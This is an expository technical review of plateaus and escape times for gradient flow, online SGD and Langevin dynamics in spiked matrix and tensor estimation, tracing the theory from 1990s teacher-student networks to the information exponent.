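# Plateaus and Convergence Times of Gradient Methods in Spiked Matrix and Tensor Estimation

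## The estimation problem and how progress is measured

A spiked matrix is a large table of random numbers plus a faint pattern determined by a single direction. A spiked tensor is the same but has three or more indices, so the numbers form a block instead of a table. Statisticians call the hidden direction the spike, and the task is to find it from the noisy numbers alone. The matrix version is a standard model of principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises data by the directions along which they vary most. Montanari and Richard (2014), in *A statistical model for tensor PCA*, introduced the tensor version for data with more than two indices, such as video, or ratings that also record time and context.

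Gradient methods start from a guess, compute how the loss (a measure of misfit) changes as the guess moves, and take small steps that reduce it. On spiked matrices and tensors, they often go through a plateau, a long period with no visible progress, and then improve quickly. These models allow an unusually exact account of the plateau because two numbers describe the state of the search in any number of dimensions.

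### The data and the loss

Let v be an unknown vector of length one in n dimensions. One sample of data is

Y = λ v⊗…⊗v + W,

with k factors of v. The entry of Y at position (i₁, …, i_k) is λ times the product of the matching coordinates of v, plus an independent Gaussian number with mean zero and variance one. The integer k is the order of the tensor: k = 2 gives the spiked matrix model, Y = λvvᵀ + W, and k ≥ 3 the spiked tensor model. The signal-to-noise ratio λ sets the strength of the spike.

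An estimator has to combine a very large number of entries, because the signal in any one of them is tiny compared with the noise. If the coordinates of v all have similar size, that size is about 1/√n. At n = 10,000 and λ = 1, the signal then adds 0.0001 to an entry of a matrix and 0.000001 to an entry of an order-3 tensor, while the noise in each entry has size one. For even k, v and −v produce the same tensor, so the spike can be recovered only up to its sign, however much data is available.

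The usual loss compares the data with the tensor that a guess x would produce:

L(x, Y) = ‖Y − x⊗…⊗x‖²,

the sum of squared differences over all n^k entries. For x of fixed length, minimising it amounts to maximum likelihood estimation, which for k ≥ 3 is NP-hard in general (typical random instances may still be easier than the worst ones).

The population loss Φ is the average of L over the noise. Expanding the square gives three terms. The first, ‖Y‖², averages to λ² + n^k and does not involve x. The cross term, −2⟨Y, x⊗…⊗x⟩, loses its noise part in the average, and since the inner product of v⊗…⊗v with x⊗…⊗x is just ⟨v, x⟩^k, what remains is −2λ⟨v, x⟩^k. The last term is ‖x‖^(2k). Now write m = ⟨x, v⟩ for the overlap between guess and spike, and r² = ‖x‖² − m² for the squared length of the part of x perpendicular to v. Then

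Φ(x) = −2λm^k + (m² + r²)^k + constant.

The expected loss depends on x only through m and r². Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022), in *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*, call such numbers summary statistics and prove that the whole distribution of the loss at a given x, not only its mean, depends on m and r² alone. This is because rotations do not change the distribution of Gaussian noise, so only the position of x relative to v can matter.

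Theorists use the overlap m to measure an algorithm's progress, but the algorithm cannot compute m because v is unknown. Weak recovery means that m stays above some fixed positive number as n grows, and strong recovery means that m tends to one (for x of unit length, and up to sign when k is even). The escape time is the number of steps until m first reaches a fixed value independent of n, such as 0.5.

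### Gradient flow, online SGD and Langevin dynamics

Gradient flow is descent with infinitely small steps:

dx/dt = −∇Φ(x).

Some papers replace the population loss Φ with the loss on one fixed, noisy dataset. This difference is important because the flow on the population loss is noise-free.

Online stochastic gradient descent (online SGD) takes steps of a finite size δ and uses a fresh sample for each:

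x_ℓ = x_(ℓ−1) − δ∇L(x_(ℓ−1), Y_ℓ).

Online stochastic gradient descent uses a new sample at each step, so a long plateau takes more data as well as more time. For a matrix, the update is x + 2δ(Y + Yᵀ)x − 4δ‖x‖²x, where x is the current guess, Y is the new sample and δ is the step size. The update multiplies the guess by the data, adds a little of the result to the guess, and shrinks it slightly to control its length. Much of the theory sets δ = c/n for a constant c. This is the critical step size, at which gradient noise begins to alter the average motion. One unit of gradient-flow time then takes n/c steps, or 10,000 samples when n = 10,000 and c = 1.

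Langevin dynamics is gradient flow with added noise:

dx = −β∇H(x) dt + √2 dB,

where H is the loss of a fixed dataset up to scaling, B is Brownian motion, and x stays on a sphere. The inverse temperature β sets the balance. At β = 0 the guess wanders at random, and as β grows the motion approaches gradient flow. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2018), in *Algorithmic thresholds for tensor PCA*, analyse this whole family together. The randomness has a different origin here than in online SGD. Online SGD gets new noise from each new sample, while in Langevin dynamics the noise in the data stays frozen and the algorithm supplies its own.

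### Why a random start is nearly perpendicular to the spike

Someone who knows nothing about v can do no better than pick a random direction. Take x uniformly from the unit sphere and rotate the coordinate axes so that v lies along the first one. The overlap m is then the first coordinate of x. The squares of the n coordinates add up to one, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so the average of m² is 1/n. A typical overlap therefore has size 1/√n: 0.1 for n = 100, 0.01 for n = 10,000 and 0.001 for n = 1,000,000. The corresponding angles between x and the line through v are about 84°, 89.4° and 89.94°. In high dimension, almost all points on the sphere are nearly perpendicular to any given direction.

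For large n, the rescaled overlap √n·m at a random start follows a standard normal distribution. Its spread does not narrow as n grows, so it continues to vary from draw to draw, and in about 8% of draws |m| is less than a tenth of 1/√n. Large overlaps are extremely rare. At n = 10,000, an overlap of 0.1 is ten standard deviations from the mean, and the chance of drawing one at least that large is below 10⁻²². Restarting until the draw gives a warm start, meaning an overlap that does not shrink with n, is therefore hopeless. A warm start has to come from side information or another computation.

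### What a plateau looks like

When x is constrained to length one, m² + r² = 1 and the population loss is −2λm^k plus a constant. The loss falls by 2λ as m rises from 0 to 1, and at overlap m it has fallen by a fraction m^k of that amount.

At n = 10,000, a typical random start has an overlap m of about 0.01, which gives one part in 10,000 of the loss's total fall for a matrix and one part in a million for an order-3 tensor. If the method raises the overlap tenfold, to 0.1, the loss has covered 1% of its fall for the matrix and 0.1% for the tensor. Even at m = 0.5, it has covered only 25% and 12.5%. On a plot scaled to show the whole fall, the loss curve looks flat while the overlap grows tenfold, so a flat loss is weak evidence that the search has stalled. The curve of m also looks flat at first, because a climb from 0.01 to 0.02 is hard to see on a scale from 0 to 1, but its rise becomes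 visible earlier than the fall in the loss.

The same formula shows why progress is slow at first. The slope of the loss in m is −2kλm^(k−1). At a typical random start, its magnitude is smaller than at m = 1 by a factor of n^((k−1)/2). For n = 10,000, this factor is 100 for a matrix and 10,000 for an order-3 tensor.

If x is free to change its length, the term (m² + r²)^k changes too, so an early drop in the loss may mean only that the length has settled. The loss on a single sample is an even less reliable measure of progress, because it includes the squared size of the noise. For a matrix with n = 10,000, that quantity is about 10⁸ and varies by about 14,000 from sample to sample, while the entire drop of interest is 2λ. These are good reasons to plot m and r² directly, as Ben Arous and colleagues (2022) do in their simulations of matrices with n = 1,500 and n = 2,000.

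### One scale for the strength of the signal

Papers on this problem differ over where they put the factors of n, and the same result can look quite different in two of them. One rule converts between them. Averaging M samples leaves the signal as it is and divides the noise by √M. Multiplying the average by √M brings the noise back to variance one, and the outcome is a single sample whose spike has total strength

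S = λ√M.

For a method that holds all M samples at once, λ and M matter only through S, because the average of the samples contains all their information about v. For online SGD, the rule is only an accounting convention, since two runs with the same S but different λ may behave differently.

Ben Arous and colleagues (2018) multiply the signal by an extra √n, so their λ corresponds to S = λ√(nM). Their aside on trading signal for samples has a slip in the exponent, since a single observation with λ = n^α matches M = n^(2α) observations with λ of order one, not M = n^(α/2). Montanari and Richard multiply a unit spike by β and use noise with variance of order 1/n, which gives S = β√(n/k) for their single observation. Li (2025), in *A Smooth Computational Transition in Tensor PCA*, multiplies a spike of length √n by κ, so S is κn^(k/2) up to a constant that depends on k.

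The rule also resolves some apparent contradictions. *Stochastic gradient descent in high dimensions for multi-spiked tensor PCA* (Ben Arous, Gerbelot and Piccolo, 2024) finds that online SGD needs on the order of n^(k−2) samples. Because the signal there has an extra factor of √n, this is equivalent to n^(k−1) samples on the unit scale, and both give S of order n^((k−1)/2).

On the common scale the known levels are these, with constants and logarithms left out:

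| What becomes possible | Order of S | S for k = 3, n = 10,000 | Samples needed at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation by any means, for every k; for matrices, also by efficient methods | √n | 100 | 10,000 |
| Tensor estimation by the best known efficient methods | n^(k/4) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Tensor estimation by plain gradient methods from a random start | n^((k−1)/2) | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |

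With k = 2 all three formulas give √n, so matrices show no such gap. For k = 3 and n = 10,000 plain gradient methods need ten times the signal of the best efficient ones, or a hundred times the samples. (A single order-3 sample at this size has 10¹² entries, so the last column describes scaling and not an experiment that anyone will run.)

Not every entry in the table is proved. In the matrix case, computing the leading eigenvector suffices above the threshold, and no method can detect the spike below it. For tensors, researchers have proved that efficient methods work above n^(k/4), among them tensor unfolding, which rearranges the tensor into a matrix and applies ordinary PCA. They conjecture that no efficient method works below this level, and support this with lower bounds for several broad classes of algorithm and reductions from other problems believed to be hard. The boundary is also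 less sharp than the word "threshold" suggests. Li proves that an efficient method succeeds when S is any positive constant times n^(k/4), however small the constant, although the power of n in the running time may rise as the constant falls.

Ben Arous and colleagues (2018) prove that two plain gradient methods, gradient flow and Langevin dynamics, succeed from random starts with positive overlap when S exceeds n^((k−1)/2) by any positive power of n. They conjecture that these methods fail below that level, but prove this only for special starting distributions that depend on the noise in the data.

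The last row of the table is a limit on plain gradient methods, and a modest change to the algorithm can move it. *Averaged Annealed Markov Chains Achieve the Algorithmic Threshold for Tensor PCA* (Das and Schramm, 2026) shows that a local method can get down to n^(k/4) from a random start if it also averages its own path. The second part of the work does this for Langevin dynamics when k is odd. The method runs the dynamics at high temperature, averages the positions visited, and starts a colder run from that average. When k is even, it needs a variant that averages products of coordinates.

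### Three meanings of "several timescales"

The abstract of Ben Arous and colleagues (2022) lists "multimodal timescales to convergence" among the surprising phenomena in these models. The body of the paper never discusses or defines the phrase, which could mean at least three things.

A single run can pass through phases of different speed. In a diffusive phase, the summary statistics stay near a fixed point and move randomly, only by amounts of order 1/√n. In a ballistic phase, they change visibly and follow an ordinary differential equation. A run may begin in either phase and switch more than once. A single plot of m against time is enough to show these phases.

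Runs on the same problem can also differ in how long they take or where they end up. Some of this variation comes from the random start, whose rescaled overlap √n·m stays random no matter how large n is. The clearest case in the paper is a small two-layer neural network that learns to separate two clouds of points. In the limit of tight clouds, half the random starts reach the best classifier after a number of steps proportional to n. The other half appear to converge just as fast, but to a classifier that gets half the data wrong, and they leave it only on a much longer timescale, if at all. This is probably the nearest match to the word "multimodal", since a histogram of convergence times would have more than one peak, though it would take many runs to see them.

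One dataset can contain several spikes, each with its own escape time. Ben Arous, Gerbelot and Piccolo prove that online SGD, with one estimate for each spike, finds the spikes one after another, which they call "sequential elimination". Once the overlap between one estimate and one spike passes a critical size, that estimate's overlaps with the other spikes become small, and so do the other estimates' overlaps with that spike. The overlap of the next pair can then grow. Measuring progress therefore requires tracking the overlap of every estimate with every spike, and a plateau can precede the recovery of each new spike.

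## 1995 to 2018: plateaus in the theory of online learning

By 1995, physicists were explaining plateaus with equations for a few overlaps, almost twenty years before Montanari and Richard introduced tensor PCA. They studied a small neural network with several hidden directions to find. *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (Saad and Solla, 1995) builds on work by Biehl and Schwarze and studies how one network learns to reproduce another.

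### A student network and a teacher network

The teacher is a fixed network that labels the data. The student is a network of the same form whose weights the algorithm adjusts. Both receive an input z of n independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one. Each hidden unit applies an S-shaped function g, with values between −1 and 1, to the inner product of z with the unit's weight vector. The output is the sum over the hidden units, Σ g(⟨v_j, z⟩) for the teacher and Σ g(⟨x_i, z⟩) for the student. Physicists call this a soft committee machine, "committee" because the units count equally in the sum and "soft" because each unit's output can take intermediate values.

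The teacher vectors v_j have length one and are perpendicular to each other. They correspond to the spikes, and the student vectors x_i correspond to the estimates. Here both networks have K units, so the student can match the teacher perfectly. The loss on one input is half the squared difference between the two outputs.

Saad and Solla train the student by online SGD with a step of the critical size c/n (they write η for c):

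x_i → x_i + (c/n) e_i z.

Here e_i is the teacher's output minus the student's, multiplied by the slope of g at unit i. The input affects e_i only through the inner products a_i = ⟨x_i, z⟩ and b_j = ⟨v_j, z⟩. For large n these 2K numbers are jointly Gaussian, and their covariances are the overlaps m_ij = ⟨x_i, v_j⟩, the inner products Q_ik = ⟨x_i, x_k⟩ between student vectors, and the fixed inner products between teacher vectors. The average change in m and Q therefore depends on m and Q alone. With time α measured as the number of samples divided by n, the equations are

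dm_ij/dα = c E[e_i b_j],

dQ_ik/dα = c E[e_i a_k + e_k a_i] + c² E[e_i e_k],

where E is the average over inputs. For K = 3 the system has fifteen unknowns, nine overlaps and six entries of Q, whether n is a thousand or a billion.

*Finite-size effects in on-line learning of multilayer neural networks* (Barber, Saad and Sollich, 1996) shows that the c² term comes from multiplying out one step. The product of two updated student vectors contains (c²/n²) e_i e_k ‖z‖². Since ‖z‖² is close to n, this is about (c²/n) e_i e_k, which is of the same order in n as the ordinary gradient terms. The overlaps m_ij have no such term because they are linear in x_i. Ben Arous and colleagues later named the c² term the population corrector, and they credit the work on teacher-student networks with first observing it.

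### The symmetric fixed point

In the numerical solutions for K = 3 and c = 0.1, the loss first falls quickly and then stays level for a long time. During this plateau all student units are nearly interchangeable. To find where they have stalled, Saad and Solla drop the c² term, give every student unit the same length and the same overlap with every teacher unit, and solve for the point where nothing changes:

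Q* = 1/(2K − 1),  m* = 1/√(K(2K − 1)).

For K = 3 this gives Q* = 0.2 and m* ≈ 0.26. Every student vector is then the same multiple of v₁ + v₂ + v₃ and makes an angle of about 55° with each teacher vector, so the student has learned only the average of the teacher's directions. Its population loss is 0.0203, compared with 0.5 for a student whose weights are all zero, so about 96% of the possible improvement comes before the plateau. In the spiked models, by contrast, a random start is already on the plateau.

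The fixed point is unstable because of a feedback between overlap and pull. In the equation for m_ij, teacher unit j pulls student unit i with a strength proportional to 1/√(2(1 + Q) − m_ij²), where Q is the squared length of x_i. The pull gets stronger as the overlap grows. A student unit that happens to be slightly closer to one teacher unit moves towards it faster, while its overlaps with the others shrink. Near the fixed point such a difference grows as e^(cα/τ), with

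τ = (π/2K)(2K − 1)^(1/2)(2K + 1)^(3/2).

This is 21.7 for K = 3 and approaches 2πK for large K. The growing difference does not change the population loss to first order, so the curve stays flat while the units are already separating. Once the difference is large, each student unit specialises on one teacher unit and the loss falls to zero exponentially.

The c² term also raises the plateau, because gradient noise gives each student vector an extra component outside the span of the teacher vectors. For K = 3, an extra component with squared length 0.01 adds about 0.008 to a loss of 0.0203. The term also prevents the student from converging to the perfect solution when the step size c exceeds roughly √3π/K (to first order in 1/K).

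### How long the symmetric plateau lasts

If the initial difference between units is d₀ and the plateau ends when it reaches some visible size d₁, exponential growth gives a length of

α ≈ (τ/c) log(d₁/d₀).

Biehl, Riegler and Wöhler (1996), in *Transient dynamics of on-line learning in two-layered neural networks*, derived this dependence on the initial conditions and confirmed it in simulations. They also found runs that pass through several plateaus, each at a lower loss than the one before. At a random start, the overlaps, and therefore the differences between them, have size about 1/√n. The logarithm is then ½ log n plus a constant, so the number of samples grows as n log n.

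With K = 3, c = 0.1 and d₁ = 0.1, the difference has to grow from 0.01 to 0.1 when n = 10,000, which takes α ≈ 500, or 5 million samples. When n = 1,000,000, the difference starts at 0.001 and α doubles to about 1,000, or a billion samples. Nearly all of the increase in samples comes from the factor n in the definition of α.

The plateaus reported in 1995 were long partly because Saad and Solla started from very small overlaps. They drew them from the interval between 0 and 10⁻¹², a size typical of a random start only at n = 10²⁴. By the same formula, an initial difference of 10⁻¹² makes the plateau eleven times as long as it would be at n = 10,000. In *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning*, Richert, Worschech and Rosenow (2021) also found that the plateau length depends on the logarithm of the variance of the initial overlaps. They describe the length as inversely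 proportional to that logarithm, but exponential growth makes it linear in the logarithm, with a negative slope.

If the plateau lasts until the student units differ, making them differ sooner should shorten it. Barber and colleagues tried this by adding a term to the loss that favours a fixed ranking of the student units by length. In their example with two student units and one teacher unit, the initial collapse into the symmetric state disappeared. However, the term prevents full convergence when the teacher vectors have equal lengths, unless it weakens during training. Vicente and Caticha (1997), in *Functional Optimisation of Online Algorithms in Multilayer Neural Networks*, instead optimised the update rule and found much shorter plateaus than with ordinary gradient steps. The plateau's duration therefore depends partly on the algorithm, even when the network and data stream are fixed.

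Saad and Solla's derivation replaces each random change by its average and assumes without proof that the fluctuations vanish as n grows. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (Goldt and colleagues, 2019) proved that the equations are exact in the limit, but Ben Arous and colleagues classify the limit theorems for teacher-student networks as results for warm starts.

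The restriction is serious for plateaus. Barber and colleagues calculated the leading corrections for finite n, again with two student units and one teacher unit. From a clearly asymmetric start, the correction to the loss stays below 10% if n is above about 25c. From a start where neither student unit overlaps with the teacher unit, the same accuracy requires n above about 50,000c. The correction diverges as the start approaches perfect symmetry, and a random start comes closer to perfect symmetry as n grows. At fixed c, the fluctuations during a run are about 1/√n in size, as are the initial differences. The averaged equations therefore give the right order of magnitude for the plateau's length, but its exact length in any one run depends on chance at the start and during the run.

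### Online principal component analysis in three stages

With a single spike there are no units to tell apart, and it is possible to calculate the whole course of a run. In online PCA each sample is a vector, z = √ω s v + w, where w is noise with variance one in every direction and s is a random number with mean zero and variance one. The spike v is thus the direction in which the data have extra variance ω. Averaging zzᵀ gives the identity matrix plus ωvvᵀ. Oja's rule, which Erkki Oja proposed in 1982, is a form of online SGD for this problem:

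x → x + δ z zᵀx, rescaled to length one.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Diffusion Approximations for Online Principal Component Estimation and Global Convergence*, analyse the rule for bounded samples, with the dimension held fixed while the step size δ goes to zero. They prove two limit theorems. On the visible scale, with time t equal to δ times the number of steps, the path follows an ordinary differential equation. When all directions other than v have equal variance, its solution is a logistic curve:

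m²/(1 − m²) = e^(2ωt) · m₀²/(1 − m₀²).

A run that starts at m₀ = 0 stays there for ever under this formula. The second theorem concerns the neighbourhood of such a saddle, where gradient noise matters. The magnified overlap U = m/√δ obeys

dU = ωU dt + √(1 + ω) dB,

with B a Brownian motion. Noise pushes the overlap away from zero to a size of about √δ, and the first term then makes it grow exponentially. After a while U is close to χ√((1 + ω)/2ω) e^(ωt), where χ is a standard normal number that differs from run to run.

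Li and colleagues combine these results into an estimate for a complete run. The table shows this estimate for ω = 1 and a run with |χ| = 1, with 0.1 and 0.9 as the boundaries for m². Logarithms are natural, and the general formulas omit constants.

| Stage | What happens | Approximate number of steps | Steps at ω = 1, δ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the saddle | m² grows from order δ to 0.1 | (1/2ωδ) log(0.1/δ) | 35,000 |
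| Deterministic climb | m² grows from 0.1 to 0.9 | (1/ωδ) log 9 | 22,000 |
| Settling at the spike | 1 − m² shrinks from 0.1 to order δ | (1/2ωδ) log(0.1/δ) | 35,000 |

As δ goes to zero, so does the climb's share of the run. Li and colleagues compare this to the cutoff phenomenon, in which a random process stays far from equilibrium for a long time and then reaches it abruptly. But the share shrinks slowly, from 24% in the table to 12% when the step is ten thousand times smaller.

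Chance matters mainly while the run is leaving the saddle. A run with |χ| = 0.1 needs 23,000 more steps than one with |χ| = 1. Later, with a constant step size, the estimate keeps fluctuating around the spike, and 1 − m² averages about δ(n − 1)(1 + ω)/2ω.

The three-stage estimate is heuristic, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Each limit theorem covers a fixed interval of the time t, but leaving the saddle takes a time of order log(1/δ), which exceeds any fixed interval as δ shrinks. The theorems also keep n fixed, so they do not cover high-dimensional problems. Setting δ = c/n gives an escape after about (n/2ωc) log n samples, the same n log n form as for the student network, but the theorems do not justify this step.

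### When the dimension grows as well

Wang, Mattingly and Lu (2017), in *Scaling Limit*, let n go to infinity with δ = c/n. They follow the joint distribution of the coordinates of the estimate and the spike, and state that it converges to the solution of a deterministic partial differential equation. Their version of Oja's rule allows an extra term that can favour, for example, sparse estimates. Without that term, the equation reduces to one for the overlap:

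dm/dα = cm[ω(1 − m²) − (c/2)(1 + ωm²)].

(The printed equation has ωm in one place where a constant length of x requires ωm².) The part with c/2 is again the corrector, now acting directly on the overlap because the rule rescales x after every step. If c is larger than 2ω, the overlap shrinks towards zero from any start. Below that value it rises to a level given by

m² = (2ω − c)/(ω(2 + c)).

For small c this agrees with the final error that Li and colleagues found.

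The equation gives a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Near m = 0 the overlap grows at rate c(ω − c/2), which is highest at c = ω. For ω = 1 and n = 10,000, raising the overlap from 0.01 to 0.1 takes about 46,000 samples at c = 1, but the overlap then levels off at 0.58. At c = 0.1 it takes about 242,000 samples, and the overlap levels off near 0.95.

Using the equation from m = 0.01 in this way is itself a heuristic. Wang and colleagues prove their limit in full for a regression algorithm and leave the corresponding checks for PCA to later work. Their numerical example for PCA uses a warm start with initial overlap √(ρ/2), where ρ is the fraction of the spike's coordinates that are not zero. From a random start, the overlap tends to zero as n grows, so the limiting solution is m = 0 at all times. This limit is correct over any fixed range of α, since the escape takes a time α proportional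 to log n, but it does not show when the escape happens. Describing the escape requires multiplying the overlap by √n, as the general limit theorem of 2022 does, and following it for a time that grows with n.

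## 2014 to 2021: why a random start costs more for tensors than for matrices

In online PCA, the overlap near zero grows in proportion to itself, so escaping from a random start increases the convergence time by only a factor of log n. For tensors of order three or more, the overlap grows far more slowly near zero, and the factor is a power of n. This difference first appeared in 2014, when Montanari and Richard studied a simple iterative method for their new spiked tensor model.

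### The 2014 conjecture

Tensor power iteration multiplies the order-k data tensor Y by k − 1 copies of the current guess x, which leaves a vector, and rescales that vector to length one. Wu and Zhou (2024), in *Sharp Analysis of Power Iteration for Tensor PCA*, describe it as gradient ascent on ⟨Y, x⊗…⊗x⟩ with an infinitely large step.

Take a single tensor with spike strength S and noise of variance one. If the guess x is independent of the noise, the multiplication gives

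S m^(k−1) v + g,

where g is a vector of n independent standard normal numbers and has length about √n. While g dominates, the spike contributes about S m^(k−1)/√n to the new overlap. This is larger than the old overlap m if S m^(k−2) > √n. For a matrix, m drops out and the condition is S > √n, whatever the start. For k ≥ 3, a random start with m ≈ 1/√n turns it into S > n^((k−1)/2). Montanari and Richard conjectured that this level is both necessary and sufficient for power iteration from a random start. Their proof needed S of order n^(k/2), which is larger by a factor of √n.

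For k = 3 and n = 10,000, the conjectured level is S = 10,000. At twice that level (S = 20,000), an overlap of 0.01 grows to about 0.02, 0.08, 0.79 and 1.00 over four iterations. At half the conjectured level (S = 5,000), the spike's contribution to the overlap falls to 0.005 and then to 0.00125, and the noise outweighs it.

A warm start removes the need for most of this extra signal. Montanari and Richard also analysed approximate message passing, which modifies power iteration to correct for the dependence between the guess and the noise. They calculated that for k = 3, a starting overlap of about 0.41 is enough to reach a final overlap of 0.9 at a signal that corresponds to S ≈ 155 when n = 10,000.

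The conjecture was nearly right. Its derivation treats the guess as independent of the noise, which is true only in the first iteration. Wu and Zhou tracked the dependence through polynomially many iterations and proved that the method still works when S is below n^((k−1)/2) by a power of log n. Each iteration adds a random overlap of about 1/√n, so a run whose overlap has not started to grow effectively gets a new random start every time. If S is a fraction γ of the conjectured level, a single draw is enough to start that growth when √n·|m| exceeds about γ^(−1/(k−2)). For k = 3 and γ = 1/4, this threshold is four standard deviations, which about one draw in 16,000 exceeds, though several moderately favorable draws in a row can have the same effect sooner.

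Wu and Zhou also prove that a stopping rule works without any knowledge of v. The rule stops the iteration once two successive guesses have an inner product of at least 1/2 in absolute value. During the plateau, successive guesses are nearly perpendicular.

### Growth near zero overlap

Gradient flow on the population loss has the same difficulty with no noise at all. On the unit sphere the loss is −2λm^k plus a constant. The flow can move x only along the sphere, and the part of v that points along the sphere at x has squared length 1 − m². Hence

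dm/dt = 2kλ m^(k−1)(1 − m²).

While m is small the last factor is close to one. With C = 2kλ this leaves

dm/dt = C m^(k−1).

For k = 2 the solution is m(t) = m₀e^(Ct), and the time to reach a fixed overlap ε is

T = log(ε/m₀)/C.

For k ≥ 3, integrating m^(−(k−1)) dm = C dt from m₀ gives

m(t) = m₀ [1 − (k−2) C m₀^(k−2) t]^(−1/(k−2)),

T = (m₀^(−(k−2)) − ε^(−(k−2))) / ((k−2)C).

The table shows T for n = 10,000, ε = 0.5 and C = 1, with the starting overlap written as m₀ = z/√n.

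| Start | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = 2 (m₀ = 0.02) | 3.2 | 48 | 1,248 |
| z = 1 (m₀ = 0.01) | 3.9 | 98 | 4,998 |
| z = 0.1 (m₀ = 0.001) | 6.2 | 998 | 499,998 |

Restoring the factor 1 − m² changes the times only slightly, from 3.9 to 4.1 and from 98 to 98.5. The last row also gives the times for a typical start (z = 1) at n = 1,000,000, because the formula depends on z and n only through z/√n. A hundredfold increase in dimension therefore adds 2.3 units of time for a matrix, but multiplies the time by about 10 for k = 3 and by 100 for k = 4.

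A tensor run is also flatter than a matrix run for most of its length, and then rises more abruptly. The overlap m grows at the relative rate C m^(k−2), which is constant for a matrix, so every doubling takes 0.69 units. For k = 3 the rate is proportional to m. The doubling from 0.01 to 0.02 takes 50 units, the next one takes 25, and the climb from 0.1 to 0.5 takes 8. For k = 4 the first doubling takes 3,750 of the 4,998 units.

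Researchers have disagreed about what makes the tensor problem hard from a random start. Montanari and Richard suspected the noisy objective's many local optima, whose number grows exponentially with n. Ben Arous and colleagues (2018) concluded from their proofs for gradient flow and Langevin dynamics that the main obstacle is the weak signal near m = 0, where almost all random starts lie. The noise-free calculation supports their conclusion, because the flow still takes a time of order n^((k−2)/2) even though the population loss for m > 0 falls steadily all the way to the spike. It doesn't rule out that local optima add to the difficulty when an algorithm reuses one noisy dataset.

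### How much the escape time varies between random starts

At a random start, z is approximately standard normal, so the same formulas give the spread of escape times across runs. The calculations in this subsection use only the drift and leave out gradient noise.

For a matrix,

T = (½ log n + log ε − log|z|)/C.

Only log|z| varies between runs, and its distribution does not depend on n. In 90% of draws, |z| lies between 0.063 and 1.96. With C = 1, the corresponding times span 3.4 units at every n, from 3.2 to 6.7 when n = 10,000. For large s, the chance that a run takes more than s units longer than one starting with z = 1 is about 0.8e^(−s), so much longer delays are rare. The ½ log n term is common to all runs and grows with n, so the relative differences between their times shrink.

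For k ≥ 3 chance multiplies the time instead of adding to it:

T ≈ n^((k−2)/2) / ((k−2) C |z|^(k−2)).

Over the same 90% of draws, the slowest run takes about 30 times as long as the fastest for k = 3 and about 1,000 times as long for k = 4. Raising the dimension does not narrow this spread. The density of |z| at zero is √(2/π) ≈ 0.8, so for large t

P(T > t) ≈ 0.8 √n / ((k−2)Ct)^(1/(k−2)).

This power-law tail falls like 1/t for k = 3, just too slowly for the mean to be finite, and more slowly still for larger k. The median is only about 146 units for k = 3 and n = 10,000. An average over simulated runs would depend mostly on the few slowest, so the median is the better summary. The extreme tail comes from starts with an overlap far below 1/√n, where even weak gradient noise can change the overlap substantially, so the tail does not predict convergence times for online SGD.

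For odd k the sign of z matters as well. The drift C m^(k−1) is positive on both sides of zero, so a negative overlap rises towards zero but never reaches it. With k = 3, C = 1 and m₀ = −0.01, the solution is m(t) = −0.01/(1 + 0.01t), which reaches only −0.005 at t = 100. Half of all random starts stall in this way. For even k the drift has the same sign as m, so a negative start leads to −v.

Ben Arous, Gerbelot and Piccolo describe the same trapping for online SGD with several spikes. Many theorems avoid the problem by assuming that the start is drawn only from the half of the sphere with positive overlap. In practice, one can run the method from both x and −x, which doubles the computation. Power iteration does not stall for odd k, because it replaces the guess instead of taking a small step from it. In the example above with S = 20,000, an overlap of −0.01 becomes +0.02 in one iteration.

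### Gradient noise and the size of the step

On the sphere, online SGD rescales the guess to length one after each step of size c/n. Ignoring the rescaling for the moment, one step changes the overlap by about

(c/n)(C m^(k−1) + ξ),

where ξ is noise with mean zero and a variance that does not grow with n. For k = 3, C = 1 and m = 0.01 the drift term is 0.0001, while ξ is of order one. On any single step the noise is thus about 10,000 times as large as the signal. The signal can still win because its contributions add up in proportion to the number of steps, while independent noise adds up only in proportion to the square root.

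A rough balance gives the number of samples. After M steps the accumulated noise in the overlap is about c√M/n. To keep this below the starting overlap of 1/√n, the step constant c can be at most about √(n/M). The M steps also have to cover enough gradient-flow time. They cover cM/n units, and the escape needs about n^((k−2)/2). Inserting the largest allowed c gives √(M/n) ≥ n^((k−2)/2), or

M ≥ n^(k−1).

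The slow drift therefore increases the number of samples needed in two ways. The flow time grows by a factor of n^((k−2)/2), and the step has to shrink by the same factor to control the noise over the longer run. For k = 3 and n = 10,000, c ≈ 0.01 and the method needs 100 million samples to cover 100 units of flow time. For k = 4, c ≈ 0.0001 and it needs a trillion samples. If the signal strength is λ instead of one, the same balance gives λ√M ≥ n^((k−1)/2), the level for plain gradient methods on the common scale.

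The corrector limits the step size. As in Oja's rule, it shrinks the overlap m by a fraction of about c²/(2n) at each rescaling, so the drift outweighs it only if c is smaller than m^(k−2), up to constants. For a matrix (k = 2), any sufficiently small constant c works at every n. For k ≥ 3, a random start has an overlap of order n^(−1/2), so c has to shrink like n^(−(k−2)/2).

### The information exponent

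In *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) proved a theorem about this balance that covers much more than spiked tensors. It applies to any loss whose population average is a function φ(m) of the overlap alone and decreases steadily from m = 0 to m = 1. The theorem also assumes that the gradient noise has bounded variance in the direction of v and a total length of order √n. The information exponent is the order of the first nonzero derivative of φ at m = 0, and it determines the power of m in the drift near a random start. For a spiked tensor, the information exponent equals the tensor's order, so this report uses k for both.

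| Information exponent | Examples | Samples that suffice | Samples that are too few |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linear and logistic regression; two Gaussian clusters of unequal weight | M ≫ n | M ≪ n |
| 2 | Spiked matrix; online PCA; two clusters of equal weight | M ≫ n(log n)² | M ≪ n log n |
| k ≥ 3 | Spiked tensor of order k | M ≫ n^(k−1)(log n)² | M ≪ n^(k−1) |

Here a ≫ b means that a/b goes to infinity. From a random start with positive overlap, the final overlap tends to one if there are enough samples and the step size is suitable. With too few samples, even the largest overlap during the run tends to zero.

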